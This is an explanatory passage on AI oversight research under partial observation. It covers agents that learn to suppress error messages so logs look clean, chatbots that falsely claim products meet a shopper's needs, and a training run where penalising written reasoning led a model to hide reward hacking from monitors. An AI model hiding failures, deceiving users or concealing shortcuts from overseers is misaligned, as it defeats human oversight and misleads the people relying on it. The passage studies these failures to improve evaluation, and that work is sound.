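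Different judge models can apply the same written criterion differently. Gandhi and colleagues had the smaller model they were training re-mark 60,689 verdicts from GPT-5.4. The two models agreed 89.4% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed 72.0% of the time. The smaller model also passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed. In a separate experiment, agents trained with the smaller model as judge succeeded on 81.1% of normal AppWorld tasks, compared with 85.3% for those trained with GPT-5.4 as judge, and judging cost $316 instead of $1,607. Nobody compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with human ones, so they may be wrong too.

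A rubric's weights can also mislead readers about how much each criterion matters. Yao and colleagues found that the model writing their rubrics usually chose sensible criteria but often gave minor ones too much weight. Adjusting only the weights raised agreement with test results from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 new pairs.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better agents don't prove that DRACO credited the right steps. DRACO's citations let a researcher test this, as with the robot that slowed down for Alice in the hall. The researcher can remove the password from the step the judge named and ask for a new verdict.

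## When the evaluator cannot see what happened

Suppose Alice asks a software agent to install two programs and later reads the log. If the second installation failed and the agent suppressed the error message, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the first program. Reading the log more carefully won't help her, because it doesn't record the failure.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what an agent learns when people compare its behaviour without fully seeing what happened.

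### Comparing believed returns

In their model, Alice sees a sequence of observations o, forms beliefs about which trajectories could have produced it, and averages the returns of those trajectories:

believed return of o = Σ P(trajectory | o) × return of the trajectory

The evaluator then compares two records with the usual formula, using the returns she believes they had instead of their true returns. Her beliefs are about what has already happened, whereas Marklund and Van Roy's model uses expected future value. An ordinary learning system assumes that she saw everything, so it learns the believed returns and trains the agent to maximise them.

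In one example, the agent first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. Success adds 10 points. Failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent suppresses the error message. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log ends after the driver installation, Alice thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or suppressed a failure, for a return of −5, so her believed return is −2.

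| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | Average return as Alice sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but suppressing them looks better to Alice, so the agent learns to suppress them. A logged failure has a return of −4, while a suppressed one appears to have a return of 1 − 6q, where q is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. Suppression looks better until q reaches 5/6, or about 83%, so a bit more suspicion on her part would not change what the agent learns.

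After training, every log that ends after the driver hides a failure, so Alice is far too trusting when she assumes 50%. She is wrong about how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues point out that someone who knew the agent's policy exactly, and reasoned perfectly about it, could give correct feedback without looking at anything.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and Alice is 90% sure that a log ending after the driver hides a failure. The best policy is to stop, for a return of 1, but she estimates its return at −4.4. She correctly estimates the return from trying the installation and logging any error at −2.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that usually fails, to show her that it isn't hiding anything.

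### Why at least one of the two failures must occur

In the first failure, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the agent's behaviour looks better to the person than the truly best policy would, and the person overestimates it by more on average. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive. In the second, *overjustification*, the person underestimates the agent by less than they would the best policy, but the agent gives up true return to achieve this.

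Their theorem covers settings where each state always produces the same observation. Suppose that ordinary preference learning, with unlimited comparisons, selects a policy that is not truly the best, and that none of the truly best policies looks best to the person. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason takes one line of arithmetic:

apparent return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate

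The selected policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so apparent return minus true return is larger for the selected policy. This difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the selected policy must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best policy.

In a second example, the log shows nothing when the NumPy package installs successfully. If Alice is 90% sure that no output means success, the agent learns to skip the installation, which counts as both failures at once. If she is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long log that she doesn't want to read.

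### What Alice's beliefs could recover

The learning system could do better if it knew how Alice interprets each log. If G is the list of true returns and B is the table of her beliefs, then BG is the list of believed returns. With unlimited comparisons, the system can learn BG up to an added constant, and it then has to infer G from BG. It can recover G, again up to a constant, exactly when every change to the reward function that alters a difference between true returns also alters a difference between believed returns.

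The NumPy example meets this condition. Only one of its logs is ambiguous, and the states that could have produced that log also appear in trajectories that Alice can identify, so her other comparisons determine the missing values.

In the CUDA example, even a perfect model of Alice's beliefs cannot identify her true reward. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent had turned error messages off. Suppose Alice thinks the two equally likely. Her true reward is 10 in both cases, but a reward of 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off has the same average, so it would lead to the same answers in every possible comparison. An agent trained on this other reward would turn the messages off, expecting an average of 8 points instead of −1.5 with them on.

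Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these examples on simulated people whose beliefs the system knew. Ordinary preference learning failed in all four. Modelling the beliefs led to the best policy in three. In one of those three, the theory had predicted an ambiguity, and they attributed the success to luck. They also prove that, where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

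Even an approximate table of a real person's beliefs would be hard to get, because people differ and nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, such as whether the installation worked. They also suggest combining many quick judgements of partial records with a few slower judgements of full ones. This seems more practical for Alice, because even a handful of full records would show her how often a log that ends early conceals a failure.

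### Judging after the simulated consequences

People also misjudge behaviour because its consequences haven't happened yet, and an AI system can influence what they expect. If a chatbot falsely tells Alice that a television has the resolution she wants, she will rate the chatbot well until the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by simulating what happens next and showing the result to the evaluator before asking for a judgement.

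They tested the idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper has a requirement and a choice of three products, and the chatbot can see a table of features that the shopper can't. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the conversation right after deciding what to buy. With *hindsight simulation*, the shopper first learns whether the product meets the requirement. A larger language model played the shoppers during training and simulated the outcomes, producing 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

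A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and Alice pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

With ordinary training, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. With hindsight training, both rose. In one example, the chatbot with ordinary training claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly reported that none did.

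Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

| | Ordinary training | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
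| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings alone would have shown no meaningful difference between the chatbots. Ratings given before the outcome also correlated with the true score for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not for the other. The study is good evidence that the training produced more useful advice. But people did not supply the training judgements, and the researchers gave participants the requirements to shop for.

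### Trusting the simulator instead

Simulated outcomes can help even when the chatbot's own model produces them. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that the chatbot's words influence Alice's expectations but need not influence the simulation. If the simulator is not given the conversation, a false claim about a television cannot make the simulated television any better.

Suppose the television lacks 8K resolution, but the simulator wrongly treats it as having 8K 20% of the time. Suppose also that a suitable purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1. If a false claim persuades Alice to buy the television, the average simulated score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot tells her the truth and she buys nothing, the score is 0, so honesty scores higher despite the simulator's mistakes. If Alice had rated the conversation immediately, the chatbot would have received a good rating for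 the false claim.

Alice now has to trust the simulator. If it gave this television 8K resolution 60% of the time, the false claim would score 0.2 on average, higher than the truth. The chatbot can't change the simulated outcome of a purchase, but it can influence which purchase Alice makes, so training could lead it to steer her towards products the simulator overrates. It would therefore make sense to compare simulated outcomes with real ones for the products the chatbot recommends most, not only for a random sample.

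A simulator also needs the starting state. In the shop example, a table specifies whether a television meets the requirement. A simulator given only Alice's installation log could not determine whether CUDA had failed, and neither can she. Hindsight simulation suits cases like the overwatered houseplants, where the evidence is visible but the viewer may not foresee the damage. It helps little with the carpet, because crossing it has no later consequences to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may also not be enough for long processes with many stages.

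### Whether written reasoning can fill the gap

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question the agent about what they couldn't see. Many language models already write out their reasoning before they act, and this text may mention a failed installation that the log omits. But the agent produces this text itself, and Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover that case because they assume that what people see depends only on the state of the environment.

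Google wanted to discourage *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's checks by a shortcut that defeats its purpose. In a small training run, separate from any production model, it accidentally applied the penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

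Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible during training, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

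These figures mean that, over training, the absence of any mention of a shortcut became weaker evidence that a run had not taken one. Suppose that one run in five takes a shortcut and that the reasoning never mentions a shortcut in the other four. At the start of training, a run whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would have a 2.7% chance of containing one. By the end, the chance would be 8.3%, even if shortcuts were no more common.

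Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is complete either, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns. Reasoning is most useful when a model can't do the task without it, and the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* (2025) reports that monitoring it remains effective when a task requires several steps of thought. The digest also describes training models to admit shortcuts in their reasoning, which reduced undetected shortcuts from 88% to 6%. This lets a reader see much more, although a model that admits a shortcut may still take it.

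Newer models may put less of their reasoning in writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it do some of its thinking outside the usual sequence of steps. Evaluators therefore need to recheck how much written reasoning reveals for each new kind of model.

For Alice, an admission in the reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A record that the agent cannot edit would be better. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, builds such records into tests of coding agents by planting shortcuts whose use the test can detect automatically, without relying on human inspection or a judge model, both of which can be unreliable. This method catches only planted shortcuts, so it measures how readily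 an agent cheats but cannot show that an ordinary run was free of cheating.

### Repairing a flawed reward

Once people discover that an agent is exploiting its reward function, they don't have to start again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, from October 2025, keeps the reward function that a person wrote and learns a correction g from comparisons:

repaired reward = original reward + g

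One of its examples is a traffic system that rewards high average speed, which can lead vehicles to block the ramps onto a motorway. The original reward is flawed in how it treats blocked ramps but may be sensible in nearly every other respect, so the correction can be much simpler than a complete reward function.

The method trains an agent on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system. The reference policy doesn't have to be very good, as long as the comparison exposes what the agent is doing wrong. The method then updates g, retrains the agent and repeats the comparison.

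Suppose the original reward gives 10 points to a trajectory that blocks the ramp and 6 to an ordinary one, and a person prefers the ordinary one. To predict this choice with 95% confidence, the repaired reward must put the ordinary trajectory 3 points ahead. It could raise the ordinary trajectory to 13 or lower the other to 3. The comparison can't determine which is right, so the method adds two penalties to the usual preference loss:

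- Where the original reward already agrees with the person's choice, the first penalty keeps g close to zero for both trajectories.
- Where it disagrees, the second keeps g close to zero for the preferred trajectory, so most of the correction falls on the rejected one.

This method suits reward functions that rate bad behaviour too highly, and the paper argues that most known cases of reward hacking are of this kind. The penalties fade over time in case the assumption is wrong. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

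The correction is a neural network, so Alice couldn't read it directly. But if it is close to zero almost everywhere, she could look at the few situations where it isn't, which would be much less work than checking a whole reward function.

The comparisons in these experiments came from a program with access to the true return. A person who can't see the problem would give the method the wrong signal. If the original reward favours runs with clean logs, and Alice also prefers them because she can't see the suppressed errors, her choices agree with the flawed reward. The first penalty then discourages the correction needed to fix the reward. Before using the method, Alice would have to find some of the hidden failures another way, for example by checking whether the programs run.
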